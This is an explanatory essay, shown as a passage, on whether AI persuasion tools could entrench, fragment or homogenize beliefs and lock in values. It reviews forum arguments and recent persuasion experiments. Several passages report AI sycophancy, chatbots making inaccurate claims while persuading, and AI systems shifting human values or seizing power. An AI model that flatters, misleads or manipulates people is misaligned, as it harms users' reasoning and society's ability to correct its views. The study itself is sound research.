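# AI Persuasion Tools, Ideological Fragmentation and Value Lock-in

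## The argument and where it came from

Some writers on AI risk worry about how AI will affect people's beliefs before anyone builds an AI powerful enough to settle the future. They argue that companies, governments and movements will use AI to change or reinforce what people believe. As the tools improve, beliefs will respond less and less to evidence and argument, and societies will either split into camps that no longer listen to one another or drift toward a single outlook. The people who direct advanced AI could then make the values of that moment permanent. This would cut short moral reflection, the process by which people and societies examine and revise their values through argument, experience and contact with other views. If values had been fixed this way in 1700, slavery would probably have lasted.

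Value lock-in is the usual name for a state in which one set of values, or one fixed division among values, shapes the future for a very long time with little chance of revision. Advanced AI here means AI that can plan and act across many domains over months, so that what happens depends mainly on what it does and who directs it. A persuasion tool is any AI system, advanced or not, that someone uses to change, reinforce or filter what people believe or value, even if its makers built it for another purpose. Ranked news feeds count, as do homework tutors that leave out part of the history. An ideology is a connected set of beliefs and values that a group, such as a church or political movement, holds, defends and passes on.

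The argument predicts three distinct outcomes. One is entrenchment, which means that a belief or value becomes harder to change by evidence or argument. For example, a retired engineer who thinks a vaccine harmed his wife might discuss it every evening with an assistant trained on customer ratings. He rates it well when it finds studies that support him. Five years later, he has a ready answer to any objection a doctor raises. His view is no more extreme or common than it was, but evidence and argument no longer change it.

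Fragmentation is the division of a society into groups that no longer share sources or standards of evidence and are no longer willing to be persuaded by one another. For example, two congregations in one town might each have their own tutor for the children and their own news summaries, and each might warn its members that the other's AI assistant manipulates people. If the town's water turned brown, the two congregations would not accept test results from the same laboratory.

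Homogenization is a fall in the variety of beliefs or values across a population. It can happen without anyone trying to convert others. Suppose people in Lagos, Lima and Osaka tend to disagree about whether to move an ageing parent into a care home. If they all ask the same few AI assistants for advice, their views could converge over twenty years.

Polarization, a looser term that appears throughout the debate, can mean an even split of opinion, a large distance between positions, or hostility between camps. None of these is the same as fragmentation. For example, members of two parties may detest each other and still read the same newspapers and accept the same election count.

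### From a forum remark to a forecast

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has worked on cryptography, AI safety and decision theory, gave an early statement of the worry. (Forethought's interview with him, *Could AI help solve philosophy*, briefly introduces his work.) Dai imagined a system in which a user enters any conclusion, including a moral one, and a target audience, and gets back the most convincing arguments for that conclusion. Once such a system existed, he thought, nobody could take part in a discussion, online or offline, without risking having their values hijacked.

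A convincing argument is normally some evidence for its conclusion, because people find convincing arguments more easily for true claims than for false ones. But suppose a machine can produce an equally convincing case for a claim whether it is true or false. The probability of hearing a convincing argument is then the same in both cases, so a careful listener should not update on it. If a listener does update, whoever chose the machine's conclusion can control what that listener believes.

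A forum user called Benquo suggested that most people may already live in Dai's world. If taking arguments at face value is a security hole, it makes sense to ignore the argument and judge whether the speaker seems friendly, using signs of group membership that are hard to fake. But people who protect themselves this way are relying on trust in their own group, and a society in which everyone does so is already some way toward fragmentation.

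Daniel Kokotajlo put these remarks at the start of *Persuasion Tools* (2020), a post on the online forum LessWrong that is also hosted by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group. He added a third, from Dai's list of unusual ways AI could end badly: "AI-powered memetic warfare makes all humans effectively insane." (Memes here are ideas that spread and compete as genes do.) Kokotajlo did not expect that to happen. He labelled the post speculation and said he thought progress would be gradual, defences would also improve, and the likely result was a moderate decline in how well societies reason together. He wrote about it anyway because he had not ruled out the extreme cases, and because even a moderate decline would make it harder to notice and solve other problems, including AI safety.

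His list of tools goes beyond chatbots. It includes analyzers, which refine propaganda by testing it on audiences; feeders, the recommendation and search systems that choose what people see; and coaches, which prompt a human who is talking to the target. He also lists drugs that make people suggestible, and inputs that make an AI switch sides, which an attacker could find by experimenting on a stolen copy of that AI. The drugs and the inputs have played little part in the later argument.

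Kokotajlo gave several reasons, of uneven quality, why persuasion tools should advance faster than the defences against them. The better ones concern data. Many persuasive strategies probably fail unless someone tunes them to a particular kind of person, and no human propagandist has had the time or the records to do that. A system with millions of conversations to learn from would. In his hypothetical example, most people in some demographic get flustered when pressed on a certain philosophical point. If the system then sympathises and changes the subject, half of them go along with a related argument a week later, compared with a tenth otherwise. Language models had also made it easy to measure a user's ideology, so developers could train a system directly to change it. And this sort of persuasion does not require general intelligence, so it could improve a good deal before advanced AI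 arrives.

His other reasons are weaker. He pointed out that the balance between weapons and armour has swung back and forth over the centuries, and that the printing press and radio may have favoured persuaders. These examples show that such balances shift, but they are little help in predicting the direction of the next shift. He also had the impression that collective reasoning had got worse over the previous decade, but some people with similar concerns have not shared it.

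He considered the forecast about ideologies the most important part. He thought ideologies would use the tools both to fortify their own members against rivals and to win converts. He expected access to the tools to be unequal, though the balance of power might stay the same if every ideology had equally good ones. Large ideologies have more money and data, their tools improve with use, and central control over the tools would discourage splinter groups. He therefore predicted a rapid transition to a world with "fewer, more powerful ideologies", each more internally unified than ideologies are now.

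Kokotajlo's argument that there will be fewer ideologies depends heavily on unequal access to persuasion tools. If good tools become cheap and almost everyone can have them, his own reasoning implies that big ideologies gain no special advantage over small ones. Members of every ideology would still be harder to win away, so cheap tools would weaken his argument for stronger ideologies much less than his argument for fewer ones.

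He also considered whether the truth would win more often if every side had powerful argument-making software. He thought this was possible but not probable, because two decades of internet use and big data had not had that effect, though he allowed that people might make it true in some domains by setting good rules for debate. He gave 5 percent credence to the idea that this problem matters more than AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. He added that it probably doesn't, but that someone should look into it more thoroughly than he had.

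### Barnes's report

Beth Barnes's *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) is a much longer analysis. She based it heavily on the ideas of the researcher Carl Shulman, but warned that it might not represent his views. She was in some ways more hesitant than Kokotajlo. She thought that people had probably exaggerated the effects of social media, that most past alarms about declining public reasoning had been wrong, and that humans should have evolved not to be easily manipulated by strangers. Short exposures to propaganda also seemed to have little effect.

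She argued that human persuasion is limited by how much personal attention people can give. A spouse or close friend, who has a person's time and trust, probably influences their views far more than any advertisement, but nobody can assign a charismatic friend to every citizen. AI companions, tutors and assistants might remove that limit even if they were no better at persuasion than a gifted human.

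She then considered what this would mean for ideologies. They already compete, and the winners tend to be those that spread aggressively and keep their members. But this selection is imprecise, because children pick up garbled versions of their parents' beliefs, luck plays a large part, and ideas that fit reality have some advantage. Persuasive AI could help ideologies keep more members and pass on their beliefs more accurately, and could make truth matter less to their success.

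Retention alone might have a large effect on an ideology's survival. If 80 percent of children in each generation keep their parents' creed, and nobody joins from outside, about a third of their descendants still hold it after five generations (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). At 99 percent retention, the figure is 95 percent. An ideology with the lower rate shrinks unless its followers keep persuading outsiders, which they can largely stop doing at the higher rate. The percentages are invented, but the gap between the two cases shows why even a tool that only keeps people in their current ideology could change which ideologies last.

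Barnes also expected fear to contribute to fragmentation. People who believe that a rival's AI could manipulate them or their children have a motive to admit only content that matches their own ideology. In the extreme, this produces completely isolated ideological "clades" (a biologist's word for branches that share an ancestor) or stable authoritarianism, where one authority controls the tools. Either way, she argued, societies would cooperate less, handle dangerous technology badly and lose the ability to reflect on their morals together.

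She thought all of this could happen without a propagandist. A company that trains an assistant on naive customer feedback will tend to get one that tells people what they want to hear and strengthens their existing beliefs. Researchers use the term sycophancy for this tendency to agree with or flatter users rather than inform them. She was also not confident that good intentions would be enough, because an effort to make AI systems truthful might lock in the assumptions of the people who decide what counts as true.

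Barnes called the threat from AI persuasion "maybe 10x smaller" than standard alignment failure, in which AI systems pursue goals of their own and take power. That figure covers persuasion as a problem distinct from alignment, but the two overlap. She also thought it reasonable to say that a quarter of alignment-failure catastrophes would involve persuasion across a whole society. Adding the two estimates together would be a mistake, because they are different ways of dividing the same risks.

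Barnes's estimate of a tenth and Kokotajlo's 5 percent measure different things. Hers is the size of the problem relative to alignment, while his is the chance that the problem is bigger than alignment. A person could consistently hold both, thinking the problem is probably much smaller but might be larger. Neither of them derived the number from a model. Both numbers were hunches from people who had thought about the subject for a while, and Barnes remained unsure whether persuasion was best seen as its own threat, as one example of the difficulty of alignment, or as one of many ways in which the world might change. She also came to think that she had worried too much in her report about whether dangerous persuasion would come before power-seeking AI. She suspected the bigger danger was a world where people had solved alignment in a narrow sense but still lacked the philosophical competence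 to keep persuasion from distorting their reflection.

### The objection about stickiness

The most useful correction to the argument came from a reader, Sam Clarke, who praised Kokotajlo's post but questioned its main forecast (*All of Sam Clarke's Comments + Replies*). Clarke argued that persuasion tools could do harm even if the number of ideologies stayed roughly constant instead of falling, because each ideology could grow "stickier". Debate would get harder, sources that several sides trust would become rarer, and coordination would suffer, much as distrust of public health advice fed resistance to vaccines and masks during the Covid pandemic. More speculatively, Clarke suggested that an extreme version, with sticky, splintered bubbles, could lead to moral stagnation or value lock-in.

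Kokotajlo agreed that this was a good point and wrote that "perhaps I was wrong to emphasize the change in number of ideologies." This was a tentative concession about emphasis, and he did not say that he now expected the number to hold steady.

The exchange distinguishes entrenchment, homogenization and fragmentation, which the original post had treated as one thing. Suppose a country has ten ideologies of equal size, and each year one member in twenty leaves for another. If the yearly rate falls to one in two hundred, there is a great deal of entrenchment, but a survey that counted adherents would show no change. If eight of the ideologies die out while people move as freely as ever between the remaining two, there is homogenization without entrenchment, and a persuasive newcomer could reverse it. Fragmentation depends on whether the ten groups still read the same things and can still be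 moved by one another's reasons, so a country could have ten entrenched ideologies whose members all use the same official statistics.

Evidence for one outcome is not automatically evidence for another. This also helps answer the objection that an argument predicting both division and uniformity can never be wrong. Part of the answer is that the two can occur at different scales. Kokotajlo's ideologies become more uniform internally even where the differences between them persist, so a society can homogenize within its groups and fragment between them. The objection still has some force, because a forecaster who counts every change in the variety of opinion as a success has not predicted much. Kokotajlo, Barnes and Clarke all forecast that views will become harder to change. If that did not happen, the existence of many camps or few would not by itself be a reason to expect lock-in.

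### The six premises

Neither Kokotajlo nor Barnes set the argument out in numbered steps. Put together with Clarke's correction, it needs six.

1. Before advanced AI exists, persuasion tools become much better at changing beliefs or fixing them in place.
2. People and groups use the tools, on others and on themselves.
3. The result is entrenchment, together with fragmentation or homogenization.
4. That state lasts until someone builds advanced AI.
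5. The values that prevail at that point then become very hard to change.
6. Those values are worse than the ones that moral reflection would have reached.

The first five claims are empirical, but they require quite different kinds of evidence. Experimenters can test today's persuasion tools on volunteers, and surveys can track whether people still change their minds. The claim that values become very hard to change after advanced AI arrives has no direct precedent, so the evidence for it has to come from history, formal models and reasoning about what such systems would make possible.

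The part of premise 2 that sounds odd is people using these tools on themselves. In the discussion under his post, Kokotajlo explained that people will do this to become more faithful to what they already believe. A believer who wants help keeping the faith, or an activist who wants to stay committed, does not think of this as manipulation. Kokotajlo thought that even an effect of a few percentage points would matter across a society, and that practically everyone who did this would strengthen some false beliefs, since nobody's worldview is right in every detail.

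Premise 6 is the moral premise, though it is partly empirical. It requires a standard by which one set of values can be worse than another, and a guess about where reflection would have led. The standard need not be an objective moral truth, since someone who rejects objective morality can still say that people would have endorsed different values, by their own standards, after hearing the arguments that the tools kept from them. Without some standard, the first five premises describe a change but give no reason to regret it. Entrenchment is not bad in itself, and most people would be glad if the rejection of slavery became permanent.

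Another reader in the same discussion argued that the problem is not really about AI, because in any technological setting people are more easily persuaded to adopt some values than others, and these "attractive" values tend to win. People usually hope that deliberation makes the wiser versions of their values attractive. But if a new technology changes which values are attractive, there is no particular reason to be content with the values that win, and the change may be irreversible because the people who adopt them will not want to reverse it. The same reader doubted that persuasion deserved special attention, since education also makes people better at arguing and few find that alarming. Kokotajlo accepted most of this, but questioned why anyone should expect attractive values to be good even in a stable environment. He thought persuasion tools mattered more than other changes because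 they were already arriving and would favour whichever ideologies controlled the platforms.

None of the six premises involves an AI with goals of its own. Clarke had asked about this too, puzzled that a post on persuasion had the subtitle "AI takeover without AGI or agency" (AGI is artificial general intelligence). Kokotajlo called the phrase a mistake in retrospect, though he could see a case for it, since AI systems would be ordering everyone around if an ideology used them to entrench itself and conquer the world, even if the systems had no goals. The lock-in argument works even if the tools are obedient and their users sincere. *Partial value takeover without world takeover* considers a related possibility, in which AI systems with unusual values gradually shift human values through persuasion and cultural influence, and so shape much of the future without seizing power. The lock-in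 argument instead concerns ordinary human values that stop changing too soon.

Clarke's comment also contains two versions of the danger, which need different amounts of support. In the more modest version, persuasion tools are an existential risk factor, meaning something that makes the destruction of humanity's long-term prospects more likely without causing it directly. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 10 percent in a society that reasons about as well as today's and 12 percent in one whose factions cannot agree on basic facts. Fragmentation then adds two percentage points of risk, whatever form the catastrophe takes. If there is an even chance that persuasion tools cause the fragmentation, they add one point in expectation. This version needs only the first four premises, plus the assumption that worse collective judgement makes disaster more likely. Kokotajlo had in mind problems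 such as war, the suppression of science and the refusal to compromise, at a time when large new problems call for cooperation.

The lock-in version of the argument needs all six premises to be true. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all six together about a 26 percent chance (0.8⁶). At 60 percent each, the total is below 5 percent. A low probability would not make the argument unimportant, because the outcome would last so long. But strong evidence that chatbots are persuasive bears mostly on premise 1, so it can raise the total by only a limited amount.

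## How strongly AI systems can change beliefs

The argument's first premise is that persuasion tools will become much better at changing beliefs, or at fixing them in place, before anyone builds advanced AI. "Persuasion" can mean at least three things here. One is a single message or conversation, such as a chatbot arguing for a carbon tax for ten minutes. Another is a long relationship, such as talking to the same assistant or companion every day for years. A third is control over what information a person sees. An app that picks someone's news stories could change how dangerous they think their city is without making an argument about crime.

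The four main tools in Kokotajlo's post on the Center on Long-Term Risk website don't correspond one-to-one with these. His chatbot could work through one conversation or a long relationship. A company might first tune it to keep users engaged and later retrain it to promote a government or an ideology. A feeder controls information. A coach can benefit from whatever trust the target has in the human it prompts. An analyzer tests messages on audiences and can improve any of the other tools.

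### Barnes's three tests

Barnes wanted something more exact than the word "persuasive", and *Risks from AI persuasion* contains a test for each of three imagined systems.

In the test for a highly competent persuader, someone from a present-day industrial society is warned that they will be talking to an AI with a simulated avatar, that it can fake realistic images and videos, and that it may lie or try to manipulate them. They can then talk to it for as long as they like. The system passes if there is about a 50 percent chance that they now trust it more than other sources, and would keep choosing it over those sources for the next few days unless another system talked them out of it.

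Developers tailor the companion bot's persona to one person, who can talk to it as much as they want. The bot passes if there is about a 50 percent chance that, after some months, the person has an emotional bond with it and wants to continue. It must also influence their opinions roughly as much as a fairly charismatic and opinionated partner would, and whoever controls it must be able to choose which opinions it conveys.

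The assistant bot gives correct, relevant help with daily matters where the person knows the right answer, and it generally sounds knowledgeable and wise. It passes if, as a result, there is about a 50 percent chance that the person turns to it for advice and expects it to be more reliable than their friends on questions where they don't know the answer. The person also lets it filter much of what they see, for example by reading its news summaries, and becomes locked in to the product.

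Barnes put the chance of the first at 15 percent and of each of the others at 30 percent. Each number is the chance that the system becomes technically possible, with about $100 million of effort on top of general progress, at least a year before AI can make strategic plans over long periods. She called the numbers "very made-up".

The experiments below mostly measure something close to how well a system can win a ten-minute argument about an issue such as rail fares. A system could pass any of the three tests above without being very good at this, and one that is excellent at it could still fail them all.

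### What one conversation can do

In *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues*, Bai, Voelkel and colleagues (2025) report three experiments with 4,829 participants. Short messages written by language models shifted participants' attitudes on a range of policies, including divisive ones such as an assault weapons ban.

Conversations with AI seem to change beliefs more than static messages do. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin et al., 2025) tested 19 language models on 76,977 UK adults. Participants rated their agreement with a political stance on a 100-point scale, chatted with a model instructed to argue for it, and then rated their agreement again. The chats covered 707 issues and lasted nine minutes on average. Compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation, participants moved 9.4 points towards the model's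 side in the average condition. A conversation with GPT-4o moved people 41 percent further than a 200-word message by the same model. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby et al., 2025), an earlier and smaller study, found no clear advantage for interactive messages, so the benefit may depend on the model and the format.

Hackenburg and Tappin's team also found that larger models were more persuasive, but each tenfold increase in the computing power used for training added only about 1.6 points. At that rate, doubling the average effect through size alone would take about six tenfold increases. Post-training, the further training developers give a model after its initial training, could matter more. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and roughly equal in size, differed by 3.5 points.

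The researchers then tried to train for persuasion directly. They used 56,283 conversations to train a second model to predict which replies would change a person's opinion. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least a dozen replies and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This method, which is close to Kokotajlo's analyzer, raised the effect of a small, freely available model from about 6 points to about 9, making it at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. So a group without much money could probably build a competent persuader, whatever rules the big companies adopt. The same method added only about 0.6 points to the companies' own models.

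Kokotajlo's best argument was that tuning persuasion to particular kinds of people would bring large gains, but giving the models information about the participant added less than half a point on average, and no method of doing so added more than one point. The information was fairly limited, though. It consisted of participants' initial opinions, the reasons they gave for them and, in some conditions, facts such as age and party. An assistant with two years of someone's private conversations would know far more. The training set was also much smaller than what Barnes had in mind. She calculated that $100 million would pay for 30 million ten-minute chats, over 500 times as many as the researchers used.

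Models were most persuasive when the researchers told them to concentrate on facts and evidence. This instruction had an average effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be persuasive. Storytelling and appeals to the listener's moral values were less effective. But the models became less accurate as they became more persuasive. When the newer GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62 percent of its claims were accurate, compared with 78 percent under other instructions. The researchers estimated that a system combining every effective technique would move people by 15.9 points, or 26.5 points if they had started out opposed, and that about 30 percent of its claims would be inaccurate.

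The inaccuracy looks more like a side effect than the reason the models persuade people. In one condition, the researchers told a model to make things up, which did not make it more persuasive. A model that has to produce 25 claims in a few minutes probably runs out of accurate ones.

Chatbots change people's views of famous politicians less than their views of policies. In a study published in *Nature* in 2025, Lin and colleagues had 2,306 Americans chat with a model that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump before the 2024 election. Vargiu and Nai (2025), in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published alongside the study, put the effect at around 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. According to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*, Harris voters moved almost 4 points towards Trump after about six minutes with the pro-Trump chatbot,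 and Trump voters moved about 2.3 points towards Harris after chatting with the pro-Harris one. The effect reached double digits on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, on which fewer people probably had settled views.

### AI against skilled humans

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared the persuasiveness of several AI models with that of four groups of people: random members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants, professional canvassers, and 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Participants did not know whether the partner trying to persuade them was a human or an AI, and a control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

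Random members of the public moved opinion by 4.7 points, the debaters by 8.3, and the AI models by about 13. None of the 275 people in the first two studies had an estimated effect above the AI average. Forty-three of the debaters then practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about one point, which could have been chance.

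The AI lost its advantage over the coached debaters when the researchers held it to human speed and length. It normally wrote nearly 300 words per reply in less than a second, whereas the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. With these limits, the AI also made only 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across conditions, the number of claims correlated very closely with persuasive effect, though that correlation alone can't show that the claims caused it.

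The AI's advantage comes from an ordinary source, a large supply of relevant points. I doubt that it depends on a new psychological technique. There must be a limit to how many points a reader can take in, which gives some reason to doubt that effects will keep growing quickly in text chats.

The findings about truth are more worrying. Accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion, and people who heard more falsehoods were hardly more likely to feel that their conversation partner had made things up. Participants responded to the number of claims much as Wei Dai feared people would respond to a machine that argues equally well for any conclusion, though they did not face quite such a machine.

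A shift on a rating scale also doesn't show how the person's view changed, and the experiments count both rational persuasion and manipulation as persuasion. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (Jones and Bergen, 2024) distinguishes rational persuasion, which uses open argument that the listener can examine, from manipulation, which covertly exploits weaknesses in how people decide. Jones and Bergen doubt that there is always a clear line between the two, because a speaker can choose true facts selectively.

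People who rate an issue differently after talking to an AI may not act differently. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 UK adults, in which AI models asked people to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. Compared with a neutral chat, these conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. The approaches that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Filling the conversation with facts about the issue, for example, was among the best ways to change attitudes but the least effective of eight strategies for getting signatures. Attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. Supporters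 of an ideology could therefore gain a good deal from these tools by getting existing sympathisers to act, even without converting anyone.

### How much is left months later

In the 2025 UK experiments, 36 to 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained one month after the conversation. In the *Nature* study, about a third remained after a month.

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues went back to the people who had talked with the AI models, debaters and canvassers, and 2,782 of them rated the same issues again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers had not registered this follow-up in advance. About the same share of participants returned from the AI and human groups, and the AI's effect remained larger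 in several checks for selective dropout.

In an earlier experiment by the same team, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and professional fundraisers raised it by about 7 pence. When participants got another £1 about four and a half months later, neither effect was detectable.

Somewhat surprisingly, part of the effect remained ten months after a 14-minute chat with a stranger, which suggests that participants weren't just telling the researchers what they wanted to hear. But about six-sevenths of the effect had disappeared. If AI could influence people only through isolated conversations, premise 1 would be doubtful, because the argument depends on changes that last until advanced AI arrives.

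### From paid participants to a population

Participants in these experiments were paid for their attention. Estimating the effect on a whole society means multiplying the measured effect by the share of people who would encounter the AI, the share of those who would keep listening, and the share of the effect that would last.

Suppose a movement uses the AI from the debater study to change opinion on one issue. The AI's measured effect was 12.9 points immediately and 1.9 points months later. Suppose also that the movement can put its chatbot in front of 20 percent of adults, and that one in ten of them will stay for a full conversation without payment. Then 2 percent of adults have the conversation, and average opinion in the country moves by about 0.26 points at first (0.02 × 12.9) and about 0.04 points in the longer run (0.02 × 1.9). If half of those who saw the chatbot stayed to talk,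 the lasting shift would still be only about 0.2 points.

Even this is probably an overestimate, because it assumes volunteers respond like paid participants. People who accept an invitation to talk politics with a movement's chatbot are likely to agree with it already, and in the *Nature* study, talking to a chatbot that supported the participant's own candidate had little effect.

Now suppose the same view comes from an everyday assistant that 60 percent of adults use. If half of those users discuss related subjects with it often enough to keep the effect from fading, and it holds their opinions 2 points from where they would otherwise be, average opinion shifts by 0.6 points (0.6 × 0.5 × 2). That is about sixteen times the movement's lasting effect. All three inputs are invented, and the 2 points in particular could be far too high. But the comparison shows how a weak influence with a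 large, regular audience can shift average opinion more than a strong one that few people choose to hear.

### Reasons to expect resistance

Barnes argued that our ancestors gained from manipulating others and lost when others manipulated them, so natural selection should have removed most of the easy ways to control a person. She also noted that MKUltra, the CIA's mind-control programme, had little success, although she thought it wasn't especially well run. She added that people have long been able to fake photographs without doing much harm. In his book *Not Born Yesterday*, the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues against the idea that people are gullible. Kokotajlo listed the book among the things he would read if he looked into the subject further.

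The experiments support this only in part. Participants in the *Nature* study knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) notes, and their views still shifted. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite research in which labelling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive. But *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people resist a model they see as politically biased. In that study, ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions over three rounds of conversation.

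These results fit together if people check whose side a speaker is on much more than they check whether each claim is true. Benquo makes a similar point in remarking that it may be safer to judge the speaker than the argument. This kind of vigilance would work well against an obvious propagandist but give little protection against a source that seems to be on the listener's side.

Research on political campaigns gives another reason to doubt that the effects are large. Vargiu and Nai's realistic estimate is that political advertising shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. The propaganda studies that Barnes reviewed found effects of around one or two points of vote share, and she noted that only about 5 percent of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017. The AI conversations look more persuasive than advertising, but the comparison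 is rough because a 3-point move on a scale of support isn't a 3-point change in votes, and few advertisers get six minutes of anyone's full attention. The campaigns in Barnes's review also had little of their audience's time, often just minutes of television a week.

I think limited attention is the strongest objection to the case based on single conversations. Hackenburg and colleagues called it perhaps the most important limit on their own results, since long conversations full of facts worked best and few people may want to have them. A propagandist can instead send huge numbers of short messages, though these also compete for attention with everything else on the screen. Hinds, Bocheva and Hajszan suggest in *Can AI persuade us?* that scale, speed and coordination may matter more than the force of any one message, because many accounts repeating a view can make it look widely held.

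### When people hear both sides

Sceptics can also point out that both sides of an argument may use AI to persuade people. Jones and Bergen mention the possibility that the effects would then cancel out.

People who hear two good advocates for opposing sides might end up closer to the truth, which would be better than the two merely cancelling each other out. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 507 people across five experiments. The questions concerned little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and about half of the participants began with a false belief about the general topic. Participants chose between a true statement and a false one, read a debate in which two copies of an AI model each defended one of the statements, and then chose again. Accuracy rose from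 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI argued for one statement and people could question it, accuracy hardly changed (51.3 to 48.8 percent).

The comparison suggests that a second advocate helped people work out which side to believe. The second result doesn't show that a lone AI adviser fails to persuade, because the researchers assigned it the true statement in some sessions and the false one in others. If each came up equally often, an adviser that convinced everybody would have produced 50 percent accuracy.

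Accuracy also rose on a follow-up question about a related subtopic, but that increase was not statistically significant. The questions had right answers and the two advocates were equally capable, so the results may not extend to disputes about values, which may not have right answers, or to debates between unequal advocates. Having another AI judge the debate may not help either. Weaker models that judged the same debates did not reliably become more accurate, and the accuracy of one of them, Claude Sonnet 4, fell from 85 to 79 percent in one set-up, though that drop may have been due to chance.

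Cancellation and correction also require both advocates to reach the same person. In the *Nature* study, each camp moved towards the other after talking to the other side's chatbot. If people talk only to their own side's AI, nothing cancels its effects. Equal access for users also isn't enough if the companies that supply the models decide which positions the models will argue for. Hackenburg and colleagues raise this possibility and point out that it could shift power to those companies.

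### Trusted and repeated contact

The experiments described so far cover the first of the three kinds of persuasion, a single message or conversation, almost always with a stranger. They provide good evidence that AI systems already change opinions more than skilled people do in text, and that most of the effect fades within months. They don't measure the effects of a long relationship with an assistant or companion, or of control over what a person sees, which are the subject of Barnes's companion and assistant tests.

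It doesn't settle Barnes's test for a highly competent persuader either. Her test requires half of the people to trust the AI above their other sources, even after a warning that it might lie. Among people who opposed a stance at the start, 48 percent of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting the stance. That seems close to her threshold, but accepting an AI's view on one policy is a much smaller change than trusting it above other sources.

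Her main reply to the sceptics is that a persuader only has to become the source people trust and return to before the effect wears off, so it doesn't need to convince anyone permanently. Suppose one conversation moves someone by 10 points and two-thirds of that fades within a month. If the person has a similar conversation every month, and the effects simply add, the shift will settle at about 15 points just after each conversation and 5 points just before the next. Real effects may not add like this, since the sixth version of an argument probably persuades less than the first. Hackenburg and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether repeated conversations sustain or compound the effects.

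Regular contact would also get around the attention problem, because people already go to an assistant for help with their own affairs. It could also turn vigilance to the persuader's advantage. A farmer whose assistant has been right about his tax forms, spare parts and the weather for three years might ask it whether a proposed dam would ruin the river. It is sensible for him to trust it given its record, but that record covers questions where he could find out if it was wrong, and the dam isn't one of those. The assistant's developer could change only the answers about dams and leave the tax advice alone. The evolutionary argument is about untrusted strangers, so it gives little reason to expect him to be on guard.

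This reply also has weaknesses. Barnes used the influence of partners as her benchmark, but that influence could be smaller than it looks, since a husband and wife may agree because they chose each other for their views. She admitted that good data on it are hard to get. An assistant that pushed a political line might also lose the trust that made it useful, especially if users could compare its answers with a rival's.

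An AI that coaches someone could draw on the trust that person's friends already have in them. The debater study can't show what happens when a friend has an AI supplying the points, because all its conversations were between strangers and nobody could paste in AI-written text. *Leveraging AI for democratic discourse* (2023), by Argyle, Bail and colleagues, tested a coach-like system that suggested better ways to phrase messages in heated political chats. People became more willing to let opponents express their views, and their policy positions did not change. That is encouraging, but the system was not designed to win arguments.

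Feeders also need trust, though of a different kind. People can only be vigilant about claims that reach them, and a feeder can leave some out. Kokotajlo thought that selective reporting was a much bigger problem than fake news. If the farmer's morning summary covers every protest against the dam but skips the engineers' report, he has heard nothing false and has no claim to doubt. He also hears only one side, and in the debate experiments people became more accurate only when a second advocate argued the other side.

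## Entrenchment: beliefs that become harder to change

The persuasion experiments measured how far an AI could move people's opinions. Entrenchment is how little an opinion would move later if the person who holds it saw good evidence against it.

An extreme belief can be easy to change. A student who watches a documentary may decide that every prison should close, then drop the idea a week later after talking to an aunt who was burgled. A moderate belief can be deeply entrenched, like that of a man who thinks his town's taxes are about right and for thirty years has had an answer for anyone who wants them higher or lower.

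Confidence is also different from entrenchment. A traveller who is 99 percent sure that her train leaves at 9:10 may change her mind after one look at the departure board, while someone who is only 60 percent sure that God exists may stay at 60 percent after every sermon he hears and every atheist book he reads. A popular belief isn't necessarily entrenched either. Nearly everyone in a village may think its bridge dates from 1890, and give this up when a builder finds a stone marked 1874.

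Researchers who study AI and belief usually measure how extreme or certain people's beliefs are. To measure entrenchment, they would have to give the same counter-evidence to people who had used an AI system and people who hadn't, and compare how much each group's beliefs changed. Very few have done this, so most of the evidence below is indirect.

### Not hearing the other side, and not trusting it

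The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, in *Echo Chambers and Epistemic Bubbles* (2020), distinguished two conditions that people often confuse. In an epistemic bubble, people don't hear the other side, perhaps because all their friends read the same news. In an echo chamber, they have learned to distrust the other side, though they may know its arguments well. Exposure to the other side can burst a bubble, but it often fails against an echo chamber, whose members have already been told what outsiders will say and why.

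Suppose Ruth's minister tells her that drug companies have bought the local doctors, who will call any treatment safe. She thinks there is an 80 percent chance that he is right. She also thinks that any new treatment has a 50 percent chance of being safe, and that honest doctors would report the truth. A doctor then tells her that a new vaccine is safe. A bought doctor was certain to say this, while an honest one had a 50 percent chance of saying it, so Ruth should now be 89 percent sure that the doctors are bought (0.8 / 0.9). Her estimate that the vaccine is safe should rise only from 50 to 56 percent. After doctors reassure her about two more treatments, she should be 97 percent sure that they are bought, and the last reassurance raises her estimate that the treatment is safe by less than two percentage points.

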